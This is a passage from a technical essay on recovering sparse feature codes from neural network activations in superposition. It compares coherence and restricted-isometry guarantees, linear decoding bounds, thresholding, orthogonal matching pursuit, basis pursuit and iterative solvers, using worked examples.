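Showing that A lacks the property is easier than showing that A has it. A single nonzero sparse code that A sends to zero proves that the property fails for every δ below 1, and checking it takes one multiplication. Sampling random sets of columns might find such a code, but a million sets that pass would not rule out a failure among the 10¹⁸⁰ possible sets. Random Gaussian matrices have the property with high probability, but there is no known efficient way to confirm that a particular one does.

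These are also worst-case results, as Bandeira and colleagues note, and the property can be proved from coherence when s is small. For s columns of length one, the matrix A_SᵀA_S has ones on its diagonal and entries of absolute value at most μ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues therefore all lie within (s − 1)μ of 1, by Gershgorin's circle theorem, so the property holds with δ = (s − 1)μ. For a million features spread as evenly as possible in 4,096 dimensions, this δ stays below 1 up to s = 65, which again guarantees that codes with at most 32 active features are unique.

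Researchers can also check an individual answer. If a code reproduces the activation exactly and has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 non-zero entries, where μ is the dictionary's coherence, it is the sparsest one, whether it came from a formula, a trained encoder or a guess. For denser codes, researchers generally have to assume that the dictionary is favourable. With a trained network, they have only an estimate of the dictionary, and low coherence in the estimate does not prove low coherence in the true one.

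## What a single fixed formula can recover when the dictionary is known

The argument for optimisation starts from the premise that no linear map inverts A when m is greater than d, so no linear decoder can return the exact code of every activation. Interpretability researchers often need only approximate values or a list of the active features, and they may accept failures on a few unusual inputs. The number of dimensions that one-pass decoding needs depends heavily on what they require.

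### Interference

The simplest decoder takes the inner product of the activation with every feature direction, z = Aᵀy. Since y is a sum of directions scaled by their values, the reading for feature i is

zᵢ = xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} xⱼ(aᵢ · aⱼ)

The first term is the correct value because aᵢ has length one. The sum is interference from the other active features, each of which contributes its value times its overlap with aᵢ.

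For the three colours every overlap is −1/2, so the dark red (1/3, 0, 0) gives the readings (1/3, −1/6, −1/6). An orange with the code (1, 1/2, 0) gives (3/4, 0, −3/4). Green is active at half strength, but interference from red cancels it. Blue is absent, yet its reading is as large in absolute value as red's.

If all values lie between −1 and 1, each active feature contributes at most μ to the interference, where μ is the coherence. With k active features, no reading is wrong by more than kμ.

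### Approximate values for every input

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how many dimensions a linear decoder needs to recover all m values to within ε, whichever k features are active. The decoder can be any matrix Pᵀ. Its estimate of feature i is the inner product of y with a probe vector pᵢ, which may differ from aᵢ.

They show that on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough. By the bound above, decoding with Aᵀ works if the dictionary's coherence is below ε/k. They fill the dictionary with random entries of ±1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, implies that the overlap of two such columns exceeds μ with probability at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²exp(−dμ²/2). This is less than one when d is above 4 ln m/μ²,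 so a suitable dictionary exists. Setting μ = ε/k gives a threshold of d = 4(k²/ε²) ln m. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with d, but the required d grows with the square of k.

Nonlinear decoding needs far fewer dimensions. Classical results on basis pursuit, a convex solver, give exact recovery with d of the order of k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding can't match this, because it needs d to be at least of the order of

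(k²/log k) · log(m/k)

The proof uses the m by m matrix C = PᵀA, whose entry in row i and column j is the response of probe i to feature j. For the decoder to work, the diagonal entries must be within ε of 1, and each row must have fewer than 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k in absolute value. Otherwise, at least k of those entries in some row would have the same sign, and activating k of the corresponding features at full strength would produce an error above ε.

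The rest of the proof shows that such a row must exist if d is too small. C has rank at most d, because it is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. Noga Alon proved that an n by n matrix with ones on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries below η has rank at least of the order of log n/(η² log(1/η)). If d is below this number for n = r and η roughly ε/k, then every set of r features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. So if a graph has a vertex for each feature and an edge for each pair that does not interfere, no r of its vertices are all joined to one another. Turán's theorem limits how many edges such a graph can have, which implies that at least m²/(2r) − m/2 pairs interfere. With r = m/(4k + 1), that is enough for some row to contain 2k large entries, which contradicts the assumption that the decoder works.

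Showing that some feature directions must overlap would not have been enough, because P can differ from A. Garg and colleagues construct a dictionary whose directions are all nearly parallel but which a linear decoder can still decode. They take nearly perpendicular vectors, add the same large vector to each, and choose probes that are almost perpendicular to that shared vector. High coherence therefore makes the decoder Aᵀ fail, but other linear decoders may still work. The probes in this construction have to be long relative to the feature vectors, though, which magnifies any noise in the activation. If features and probes can have length at most one, then as ε goes to zero, each probe must approach its feature's direction and different features must become perpendicular.

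Adding a bias and an activation function such as a ReLU does not help much. For features that are either 0 or 1 and k below √m, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for any decoder that compares each linear reading with a threshold. An increasing activation function never reverses the order of two readings, so if its output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, the linear reading already separated them. The bound therefore applies to the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder.

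### A million features, a hundred active

Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out both formulas for m = 10⁶ and k = 100. Nonlinear recovery comes to about 920 dimensions and linear recovery to about 20,000, and they point out that a typical hidden size of 4,096 lies between the two. With natural logarithms the figures are

100 · ln(10,000) ≈ 920 and (10,000/ln 100) · ln(10,000) = 20,000

so they set the unknown constants in both theorems to one. A constant of 5 in the first formula would put nonlinear recovery out of reach as well.

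The larger figure has another problem, because the lower bound on linear decoding applies only when ε exceeds k^(3/2)√5/√m, which is about 2.2 here. A decoder with that much error would be useless, since always answering zero gives an error of at most 1. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they mostly assume k is of order log m, but the natural logarithm of a million is about 14, much smaller than the k used here.

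A cruder argument covers this case. For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) is at most d times the sum of all squared entries. Dividing each row of C by its diagonal entry makes the trace m, so the squared entries sum to at least m²/d. In at least one row, the squared off-diagonal entries therefore sum to at least m/d − 1.

Suppose the tolerance is ε = 1/2. In each rescaled row, the absolute values of the k largest off-diagonal entries must add up to less than 1, since otherwise some choice of signs for those k features would break the tolerance. Their squares then also add up to less than 1. Each of the other entries is below 1/k, so their squares add up to less than m/k². Hence

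m/d − 1 < 1 + m/k²

and for a million features with 100 active, d must be more than 9,800. For ε = 0.1 the same argument gives about 445,000. A layer of 4,096 dimensions is therefore too small for linear decoding of every input, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded, and 20,000 would be far too few for an accurate decoder. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a published bound for linear readouts with separate encoding and decoding matrices, the "biorthogonal Welch floor", which is a relative of this one.

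### Approximate values for most inputs

These lower bounds depend on the worst combination of active features, in which the overlaps with some other feature all have the same sign. Typical combinations cause much less interference. The overlap of two random directions is about 1/√d in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so k overlaps partly cancel and produce interference of about √(k/d). If they all had the same sign, the interference would be about k/√d.

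Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, turns this into a guarantee. He fixes the support, draws the feature directions independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and decodes with Aᵀ. Without noise, the probability that interference at a given feature reaches ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k)). Adding up this probability over all m features shows that every value is within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

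d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ)

For fixed ε and δ, this grows as k log m instead of k² log m.

Take 16,384 features, 32 of them active, with a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. Then 2k/ε² is 256 and the logarithm is about 15, so about 3,840 dimensions are enough. The random construction for *every* input would use 4(k²/ε²) ln m, or about 159,000 dimensions, almost ten times the number of features. With that many dimensions there would be no need for superposition. (A better-spread dictionary might manage with far fewer, since this number is sufficient but not necessary.)

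With a random dictionary, interference can be far larger in the worst case than it typically is. In 3,840 dimensions, 32 features active at full strength typically cause interference of roughly √(32/3840), or 0.09. But if those 32 are the features that overlap most with one absent feature, the absent feature's reading would be about 1.6, higher than the true value of any active feature. A random input is very unlikely to activate such a combination.

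Vompa's probability is taken partly over the choice of dictionary, but a trained network has only one dictionary. If which features are active doesn't depend on their directions, the share of inputs on which recovery fails, averaged over dictionaries, is at most 1%. By Markov's inequality, the chance of drawing a dictionary for which recovery fails on 10% or more of inputs is then at most 10%.

The independence assumption is harder to defend for a real network. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. When both are present, their overlap strengthens both readings, which can help. But it also raises the reading for "December" in a text about Christmas in July, and averaging over random signs doesn't remove this kind of error.

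### Which features are active

Sometimes a researcher only needs the support, which is the set of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study how to recover it when each feature is either 0 or 1, using the decoder ReLU(Aᵀy + b) from the toy models of superposition. The decoder succeeds if its output is positive for the active features and zero for all others.

They find an exact test for whether some bias b makes it succeed on every input with at most k active features. The reading for feature i is highest in its absence when the k features with the largest positive overlaps are active. It is lowest in its presence when the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps are active too. A suitable bias exists if the first reading is below the second for every feature. For directions of length one this means

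(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < 1

where one counts only as many overlaps as exist. Checking it requires the inner products of all pairs and a sort for each feature. Unlike the restricted isometry property, then, this guarantee is easy to verify for a given dictionary.

Each of the three colours has an overlap of −1/2 with each of the other two, so none of the overlaps are positive. For k = 2 the sum is 1/2, so the decoder identifies every mixture of up to two colours at full strength. Red and green together give the readings (1/2, 1/2, −1), and a ReLU with no bias keeps only the first two. For k = 3 the sum is 1, so the test fails. The test doesn't cover features of varying strength. In the orange, green's reading is zero although green is present.

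The rate at which the limit on k grows with d depends on whether the decoder must handle every support. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that for an equiangular tight frame, a dictionary in which all overlaps have the smallest size the Welch bound allows, the largest safe k is 1/(2μ), after rounding, if m is greater than d + 1. This is of order √d. For a random Gaussian dictionary, the largest safe k is at least of order √(d/log m) with high probability. Both results agree with the theorems of Garg and colleagues, in which the required d grows quadratically with k.

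If features are instead active independently at random, the decoder can handle on the order of d/log m active features in expectation. This result requires low coherence and a tight or nearly tight dictionary, meaning that AAᵀ is equal or close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

At realistic sizes, however, the constants can make the guarantee for random supports weaker than the guarantee for every support. For an ideally spread dictionary of 16,384 features in 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee for every support allows up to 37 active features. The guarantee for random supports, with a failure probability of 0.01, allows an expected number of about 25. This number is lower because the proof uses a looser inequality, not because random supports are harder than the worst case. With four times as many features and dimensions, the limits are 74 for every support and an expected 106 for random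 supports.

### Exact values in one pass

Recovering exact values is harder. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot recover every k-sparse code if m is greater than d and k is at least 2. They conclude that a sparse autoencoder must have an amortisation gap, even when the activations determine the codes and an iterative solver could find them.

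The proof needs only codes with one or two active features. Let W be the encoder matrix and C = WA, so that C has rank at most d. When feature j alone is active with value 1, the decoder must return 1 for j, so every diagonal entry of C is 1. When features i and j are both active with value 1, the value for i before the ReLU is 1 plus the entry of C in row i and column j. The decoder must still return 1 for i, so that entry is zero. This holds for every pair, so C is the identity matrix, which has rank m, contradicting the limit of d.

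O'Neill and colleagues leave out the encoder's bias but state that the result extends to it. If a feature can take different positive values, it does so because the reading must equal the feature's value at two different strengths, which forces the bias to be zero.

The argument and its conclusion both fail when only one feature is active. For the dark red, a ReLU turns the readings (1/3, −1/6, −1/6) into the correct code, (1/3, 0, 0). The ReLU removes negative interference from the readings of absent features, but it cannot correct the reading of an active feature.

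The theorem covers only some one-pass methods. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate it with three features in two dimensions, with up to two active, the same sizes as in the colour example. Yet the subtraction rule for the three colours decodes every two-colour mixture exactly. The theorem does not apply to that rule, which compares the readings instead of passing each one separately through a ReLU.

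O'Neill and colleagues limit their theorem to exact recovery of every sparse code by a single-layer encoder. They note that earlier work proved that a similar encoder succeeds with high probability if the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. Encoders with several layers can also escape the limit by refining their estimates. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a single-layer encoder makes large errors on typical activations, or that an exact method has to search.

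### Thresholding followed by least squares

A short formula can recover exact values by splitting the task in two. It uses one-pass decoding to select features, then solves for their values:

1. Compute the readings z = Aᵀy.
2. Let S be the set of features whose readings exceed a threshold τ in absolute value.
3. Set x_S = (A_SᵀA_S)⁻¹A_Sᵀy, where A_S contains the columns of A for the features in S, and set all other values to zero.

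This is the least-squares formula for a known support, applied to an estimated one. It belongs to the third of the five classes, methods that take a fixed number of algebraic or spectral steps. For 32 selected features, the last step solves 32 linear equations in 32 unknowns. The result is exact if S is the true support, the columns of A_S are linearly independent, and there is no noise.

The theorem of O'Neill and colleagues doesn't rule this out. Their encoder applies one matrix to all activations, whereas the matrix in the last step here depends on the support S, so the formula can remove interference between active features.

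Without noise, the result is also exact if S includes some inactive features, as long as the dictionary columns for S are linearly independent. The true code, with zeros for the inactive features, is then the only code on S that fits the activation. However, the formula cannot recover an active feature left out of S. With noise, extra features make the result less accurate because they absorb some of the noise.

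Whether the first two steps find the support depends on how much the active values differ. Let x_min and x_max be the smallest and largest absolute values among the active features. An absent feature's reading is at most kμx_max in size. An active feature receives interference from at most k − 1 others, so its reading is at least x_min − (k − 1)μx_max. Vompa notes that thresholding recovers the support if some τ lies between the largest reading of an absent feature and the smallest of an active one. Such a τ exists if

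k < (1 + x_min/(x_max · μ))/2

When all active values are equal in size, the condition for thresholding to recover the active features is the same as the coherence condition for a unique code. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, it allows at most 32 active features. The limit falls to 16 if the weakest active feature is half as strong as the strongest, and to 3 if it is a tenth as strong. The codes remain unique in all these cases, so the activation still contains the information that thresholding misses.

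Selecting the largest readings in absolute value can pick the wrong features. The orange's readings were (3/4, 0, −3/4), so selecting the two largest gives red and blue. Least squares then returns the code (1/2, 0, −1/2), which reproduces the activation exactly. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction error would not notice that the formula has missed green and reported a negative amount of blue. To spot the mistake, the researcher has to know that colours cannot be negative.

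The coherence condition covers the worst case, and thresholding does better on typical inputs. Vompa's derivation bounds each active value by 1. With the actual values instead, the probability that interference at a given feature reaches t is at most 2exp(−dt²/(2‖x‖²)), where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared values. For 16,384 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, interference at every feature is below 0.086‖x‖ with probability at least 0.99. A threshold then separates active from absent features if the weakest active value is more than twice that bound, or about 0.17‖x‖.

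With equal values, this guarantee holds for up to 34 active features. If one feature is five times as strong as all the others, it holds for only 10. If one is ten times as strong, the guarantee doesn't cover even one weaker feature alongside it, because interference from the strong feature could hide the weak one. Orthogonal matching pursuit avoids much of this problem by removing the strongest feature's contribution before looking for the next feature.

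## Greedy and convex solvers and their guarantees

Greedy and convex solvers use the residual, r = y − Ax, to overcome the interference that makes thresholding fail. The residual is the part of the activation y that the current code x does not reconstruct.

A dictionary of 32 features in 16 dimensions is small enough to work through by hand. Half of its directions are the coordinate vectors e₁ to e₁₆, each with a single 1. The other half, h₁ to h₁₆, are the columns of a Hadamard matrix divided by 4, which gives them length one. A Hadamard matrix has perpendicular columns and only 1 and −1 as entries. We can choose it so that every entry of h₁ is positive, and so is the first entry of every other column. Two directions from the same half are perpendicular, and two from different halves overlap by 1/4 in absolute value, so the coherence μ is 1/4.

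Suppose feature e₁ is active at strength 1 and h₁ at −0.1, so that the activation is y = e₁ − 0.1h₁. The table shows the results of applying different computations to y.

| Features | True value | Reading Aᵀy | Minimum-norm code | Reading of the residual once e₁ is fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | 1 | 0.975 | 0.4875 | 0 |
| h₁ | −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | −0.094 |
| 15 other Hadamard columns | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
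| 15 other coordinate vectors | 0 | −0.025 | −0.0125 | −0.025 |

The minimum-norm code, given by the pseudoinverse, is half of each reading because AAᵀ is twice the identity matrix. It reproduces y exactly but makes all 32 features active. Thresholding fails too, because 15 absent features have larger readings than h₁. Any threshold low enough to select h₁ selects all 16 Hadamard columns along with e₁. These 17 columns lie in a 16-dimensional space, so the least-squares step has no unique solution.

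### Orthogonal matching pursuit

Orthogonal matching pursuit, or OMP, adds one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty support and the residual r = y.
2. Take the inner product of r with every feature direction, and add the feature with the largest absolute value to the support.
3. Recompute the values of all selected features by least squares, and update r.
4. Stop if r is zero or small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

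In the example, OMP first selects e₁ and gives it the value 0.975, leaving the residual 0.025e₁ − 0.1h₁. This removes most of the interference from e₁, so h₁ now has the largest reading in absolute value, 0.094 against at most 0.025 for the rest. OMP selects h₁ next, and least squares on the two features recovers their exact values, 1 and −0.1.

The refit in step 3 makes the OMP residual perpendicular to every direction already in the support, so, as Tropp points out, OMP never selects the same feature twice. Plain matching pursuit subtracts the new feature's contribution but leaves the earlier values unchanged, so after two steps it would have values of 0.975 and −0.094 and would have to select e₁ again.

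According to Bruckstein and colleagues, OMP takes on the order of kdm operations to select k features. For 32 active features out of 16,384 in 4,096 dimensions, that is about two billion operations, whereas an exhaustive search would have to check 10⁹⁹ supports. Statisticians have used the same procedure, called forward stepwise regression, since at least the 1960s.

### Basis pursuit

Basis pursuit chooses, among all codes that reproduce the activation, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values:

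minimise |x₁| + … + |xₘ| subject to Ax = y

A change of variables removes the absolute values and makes this a linear program. We write each xᵢ as pᵢ − nᵢ, where pᵢ and nᵢ are both nonnegative, and minimise the sum of all the pᵢ and nᵢ. At the minimum, at least one of each pair is zero, since otherwise lowering both by the same amount would reduce the sum without changing xᵢ. The sum therefore equals the sum of the absolute values of the xᵢ. The program has 2m variables and d equations, and standard software finds its global minimum.

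The three colours show why a small sum of absolute values tends to produce a sparse code. The codes for the dark red are (1/3 + t, t, t), and their absolute values add up to |1/3 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0, where the code is correct. Basis pursuit fails on the orange (1, 1/2, 0), which is outside the range where signed codes are unique. It returns (1/2, 0, −1/2), the same wrong answer as thresholding. If we also require non-negative values, basis pursuit returns the orange correctly.

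For the 32 features, we can check the answer without running a solver. Let w = (4/3)(e₁ − h₁). Its inner product is 1 with e₁, −1 with h₁, and 1/3 in absolute value with each of the other 30 directions. For any code x that reproduces y,

w · y = Σᵢ xᵢ(aᵢ · w) ≤ Σᵢ |xᵢ|

The left side is 1.1, so no code for y can have a smaller sum than that. Any code that uses one of the other 30 features has a strictly larger sum, because those features count for only a third of their absolute value in the middle expression. The correct code has a sum of exactly 1.1, so it is the unique minimum. (The sum for the minimum-norm code is 2.625.)

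A modest change to OMP, which Bruckstein and colleagues describe as the homotopy algorithm, turns it into a solver for basis pursuit. The algorithm increases the selected features' values only until another feature's reading of the residual is equally large, then adds that feature, whereas OMP fits the selected features fully before adding another. It can also drop features. In the example, the value of e₁ grows to 0.9, by which point its reading has fallen to 0.075 and that of h₁ has reached −0.075. The algorithm then adds h₁, and the two values move together to 1 and −0.1.

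### Iterative thresholding

Large problems can make general-purpose convex software slow. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, needs only multiplications by A and Aᵀ and the soft-thresholding formula. It solves the L1-penalised problem by repeating

x ← soft(x + ηAᵀ(y − Ax), ηλ)

where soft(·, ηλ) shrinks every entry towards zero by ηλ and η is a step size. The term Aᵀ(y − Ax) contains the readings of the residual, so each step corrects all the values at once and then shrinks them. With η no larger than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of AAᵀ, the objective never increases and approaches its global minimum.

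For the 32 features that eigenvalue is 2, so we can take η = 1/2. With λ = 0.03 and a starting code of zero, the first step activates e₁ and all 16 Hadamard columns, and gives h₁ the wrong sign. Later steps slowly correct the sign and remove the 15 spurious features, the last at step 24. The values of e₁ and h₁ approach 0.96 and −0.06, which are too small in absolute value because the penalty shrinks them. With λ at 0.075 or above, the value of h₁ would be zero. A final least-squares fit on the two remaining features gives 1 and −0.1.

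The first step of ISTA from zero is a form of one-pass decoding. Vompa similarly compares the encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder to LISTA without the refinement. LISTA is a version of ISTA with a fixed number of steps and trained parameters.

Iterative hard thresholding replaces the shrinkage with a rule that keeps the k values largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and η = 1, its first step keeps e₁ and one wrong Hadamard column, say h₂, at 0.25. In the second step, the correction brings h₂ down to 0.006 and h₁ to −0.094. The next largest values are coordinate vectors at −0.0875, so the algorithm only just keeps h₁. From then on the support stays correct and the errors shrink by a factor of 16 every two steps. Unlike OMP, iterative hard thresholding can undo a bad selection. It never reaches the exact values, but a least-squares fit can again supply them.

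Which solver works best can depend on how the active values are distributed. Vompa notes that OMP does well when the values fall off steeply, because it subtracts the largest before looking for smaller ones. Vompa also trained sparse autoencoders with 32 active features whose encoders used either plain matching pursuit or iterative hard thresholding. In the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing activations with their reconstructions increased the loss by 0.041 with matching pursuit, by 0.100 with a single-pass encoder, and by 0.098 to 0.132 with iterative hard thresholding. In the vision model CLIP, both iterative encoders did much better than the single-pass one, with a small gap between them. Vompa attributes the difference between the two models to a few very large values in the language model's codes. But each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, so these results don't compare the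 solvers alone.

### The coherence guarantee

OMP and basis pursuit both recover every k-sparse code exactly if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

Donoho and Elad established this for basis pursuit in 2003, and Tropp extended it to OMP the following year. The same coherence condition also guarantees that the code is unique.

The proof for OMP starts with its first selection. Let M be the largest absolute value among the k active features. The feature with that value receives interference from k − 1 others, each contributing at most μM, so the size of its reading is at least

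M(1 − (k − 1)μ)

An absent feature receives interference from all k active features, so its reading is at most kμM in size. OMP therefore selects an active feature, though not necessarily the strongest, if 1 − (k − 1)μ is greater than kμ, which rearranges to the condition above.

After each least-squares fit, the residual is still a combination of the same k directions with different coefficients, so the argument for the first step also applies to the later ones. Each step selects a new active feature, so OMP finds the whole support in at most k steps. The final fit gives the exact values.

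At each step, OMP needs only one active feature to correlate more strongly with the residual than every inactive feature does. This argument therefore does not depend on the size of the weakest active feature, which limited thresholding.

The same condition guarantees that basis pursuit recovers the true code, though the proof is different. Suppose x is the true code and x + v is another code for the same activation, so that Av = 0. Then AᵀAv = 0 too, and since AᵀA has ones on its diagonal and entries of magnitude at most μ elsewhere, each |vᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values in v. No single entry therefore accounts for more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total, ‖v‖₁, so under this condition the k entries on the true support account for less than half of it. Moving from x to x + v can lower the sum of absolute values on the true support, but it raises the sum elsewhere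 by a larger amount, so x has the smallest sum.

For the 32 features the condition is k < 2.5, which covers the example with its two active features. Tropp proves a stronger result for dictionaries made of two sets of perpendicular directions, where k only has to be below about 0.914/μ. That is about 3.66 here, so both solvers recover any three active features as well. Four can be too many for any method. With the Hadamard columns in their standard order,

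e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ = h₁ + h₅ + h₉ + h₁₃

and nothing in the activation indicates which four features produced it.

When m is much larger than d, the Welch bound limits the general condition to about (1 + √d)/2 active features, which is again 32 in 4,096 dimensions. Only an ideally spread dictionary reaches this number. Among a million random directions, the largest overlap is typically about 0.11, so the guarantee covers only four or five active features.

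Tropp shows that the condition is the best possible for d + 1 equally spread directions in d dimensions, such as the three colours. But for most dictionaries, the solvers do far better than the coherence guarantee. Bruckstein and colleagues tested OMP and basis pursuit on a random Gaussian dictionary with 200 features in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery of only one active feature. They made 100 attempts for each k, with random supports and Gaussian values. Both solvers found the true code for every k up to 26, and OMP did somewhat better overall.

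### Guarantees for random dictionaries

The restricted isometry property accounts for much of this gap. As Vompa reports, basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if the dictionary has the property at order 2k with a constant δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Random Gaussian dictionaries meet this requirement with high probability for k up to the order of

d / log(m/k)

which grows almost in proportion to d, whereas the coherence limit grows only as √d.

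For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, setting the unknown constant to one gives a limit of about 545 active features. This figure only indicates the scale, because the constants in the proofs are less favourable and the guaranteed number is therefore lower. A coherence-based guarantee for 545 active features would need about 540,000 dimensions, even with a perfectly spread dictionary of a million features.

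This guarantee covers every support, as do the lower bounds on linear decoding. Basis pursuit needs far fewer dimensions than linear decoding because it doesn't require small interference. It recovers the true code whenever every other code that produces the same activation has a larger L1 norm.

Researchers who rely on this guarantee have to assume that the network's dictionary has the restricted isometry property, because there is no efficient general test for it.

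### What noise does

Real activations are never exactly sparse. Tropp observes that when k is less than d, the activations with an exact k-sparse code form a set of measure zero, so even slight random noise moves an activation out of that set. Reproducing such an activation exactly typically takes d active features, most of which fit the noise. Solvers therefore allow a small residual. OMP stops once the residual is shorter than some tolerance, and basis pursuit denoising finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among those whose reconstruction error is within the tolerance.

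A small change in the activation can still cause a large change in the code. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, call the general problem unstable for this reason, but prove that recovery is stable if the code is sparse enough and the dictionary is favourable. Bruckstein and colleagues give versions of the result for both solvers. If the noise has length at most ε, OMP finds the correct support when

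k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 − ε/(μ · x_min)

where x_min is the smallest absolute value among the active features. So the weakest feature matters after all once there is noise. In 4,096 dimensions with μ = 1/64, noise a quarter as large as the weakest value reduces the limit from 32 active features to 16. When the condition holds, the error in the code has length at most ε/√(1 − μ(k − 1)).

For basis pursuit denoising, the corresponding condition is k < (1 + 1/μ)/4, and the right-hand side is also 16 in this case. The condition doesn't depend on the noise level, but it guarantees only that the code's error is at most a certain multiple of ε, so the support may be wrong.

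In the 32-feature example, the OMP condition guarantees correct selection for noise of length up to 0.0125, but the true limit is higher. Noise changes each reading by at most the noise's length, and in the second step the reading for h₁ exceeds the next largest by 0.069. OMP therefore selects the right features for any noise shorter than about half that gap, or 0.034.

These theorems hold even when the noise points in the most harmful direction, but random noise does less damage. Ben-Haim, Eldar and Elad (2009), in *Coherence-Based Performance Guarantees for Estimating a Sparse Vector Under Random Noise*, show that with white Gaussian noise and a sparse enough code, basis pursuit denoising, OMP and thresholding all have a high probability of coming close to the accuracy of an oracle estimator that already knows the support.

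Tropp proves a weaker guarantee for activations that are far from sparse. If k is at most 1/(3μ), the reconstruction error of OMP after k steps is at most √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with any k features. With μ = 1/64 and k = 21, the factor is about 11, and Tropp advises treating the theorem as qualitative. The theorem bounds the reconstruction error but doesn't guarantee that OMP recovers the correct support.

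### Highly correlated directions

Related concepts in a language model, like Vompa's "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions, and a single such pair is enough to void the general guarantees. If two directions overlap by ρ, the code with 1 for one and −1 for the other has squared length 2, but its activation has squared length 2 − 2ρ, so the constant δ in the restricted isometry property is at least ρ. The theorem for basis pursuit requires δ below 0.414, so it does not apply for any k if even one pair among a million features has an overlap of 0.42.

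The solvers can still succeed on some inputs. Tropp's *exact recovery condition* applies to one support at a time. It holds if, for every absent direction, the coefficients of its best least-squares approximation by the active directions have absolute values that sum to less than 1. Both OMP and basis pursuit then recover every code on that support. In the 32-feature example, each sum is 1/3. Checking the condition for one support requires inverting a k by k matrix and computing the inner products of the active directions with the rest.

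Tropp also gives a version for whole dictionaries that depends less on the worst pair. The cumulative coherence μ₁(s) is the largest total overlap, in absolute value, between one feature and any s others. Both solvers succeed for every k-sparse code if

μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1

Suppose every feature overlaps by 0.4 with one other feature and by at most 0.01 with the rest. Ordinary coherence then guarantees recovery of only one active feature, while cumulative coherence guarantees recovery of up to 11. But if the larger overlap is 0.5 or more, cumulative coherence cannot guarantee recovery of more than one either.

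An absent feature that resembles several active ones causes more serious trouble. As a hypothetical case, suppose a text mentions December and a birthday present, so the features "December" and "gift" are active, both with value 1. Let their directions a₁ and a₂ be perpendicular, and suppose the direction for "Christmas" is

a₃ = 0.6a₁ + 0.6a₂ + 0.374b₁ + 0.374b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the directions of two unrelated features, perpendicular to a₁, a₂ and each other. These five directions lie in four dimensions and any four of them are linearly independent, so codes with two active features are unique. Yet the readings are 1 for "December", 1 for "gift" and 1.2 for "Christmas".

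OMP selects "Christmas" first, then uses negative amounts of b₁ and b₂ to cancel the parts of a₃ that are not in the activation. After three steps, its code is about 1.67 for "Christmas" and −0.62 for each unrelated feature. The residual is zero, so OMP stops. It has reproduced the activation perfectly without using either of the features that are present.

Basis pursuit finds the correct code here, because that code sums to 2 and the OMP code sums to about 2.9. If the two overlaps increase from 0.6 to 0.7, however, the b₁ and b₂ parts of a₃ shrink to 0.1 each. Using "Christmas" then requires less cancelling, and the wrong code sums to only about 1.71. Basis pursuit therefore selects it over the correct code, even though it has three active features instead of two.

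If feature values cannot be negative, the cancelling is impossible. Basis pursuit with that constraint recovers both examples, and so does a version of OMP that uses only positive readings. OMP still selects "Christmas" first, but then adds "December" and "gift", and the final fit sets "Christmas" to zero. The constraint helps less when the unrelated features are active, since a solver can then lower their values without making them negative.

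Even a solver that finds the right support has difficulty separating the values of two similar features. If their directions overlap by ρ, noise of length ε can produce an error of up to ε/√(1 − ρ) in the two values. At an overlap of 0.99, the error can be ten times the length of the noise. Most of the error is in how the total is divided between the two features, so a researcher could be fairly sure that a text concerned Christmas or December but not know how much of each the activation contained.

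## Whether greedy and convex solvers are closed-form methods or optimisation

Orthogonal matching pursuit and basis pursuit recover many codes that one-pass decoders get wrong, and neither involves training. If we count them as closed-form methods, the claim that recovery needs optimisation is false whenever we know the dictionary and the code is sparse enough. If we count them as optimisers, the claim may still be true, but it is no longer about gradient descent on a network.

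### The case for each label

One reason to call basis pursuit optimisation is that it is defined as a minimisation problem. Software solves it iteratively, and people who work on such problems call this optimisation. Moreau and Bruna (2017), for example, describe ISTA and its accelerated version, FISTA, as "generic optimization techniques". Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, apply the same label to a greedy solver, matching pursuit, which they use to decode language model activations and call "a method for inference-time optimization".

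Greedy and convex solvers could arguably be grouped with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which people treat as a formula even though it also minimises an objective and is computed iteratively. Like the SVD, basis pursuit has no trained parameters, gives the same answer from practically any starting point, and runs in polynomial time. Its answer is unique if the code is sparse enough for the dictionary, much as the SVD's directions are unique if no two singular values are equal.

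Both arguments are too broad. The first would also classify principal component analysis and even least squares as optimisation. The second would count all of linear programming as closed-form, so "optimisation" would mean little more than non-convex search.

### Repeated least squares

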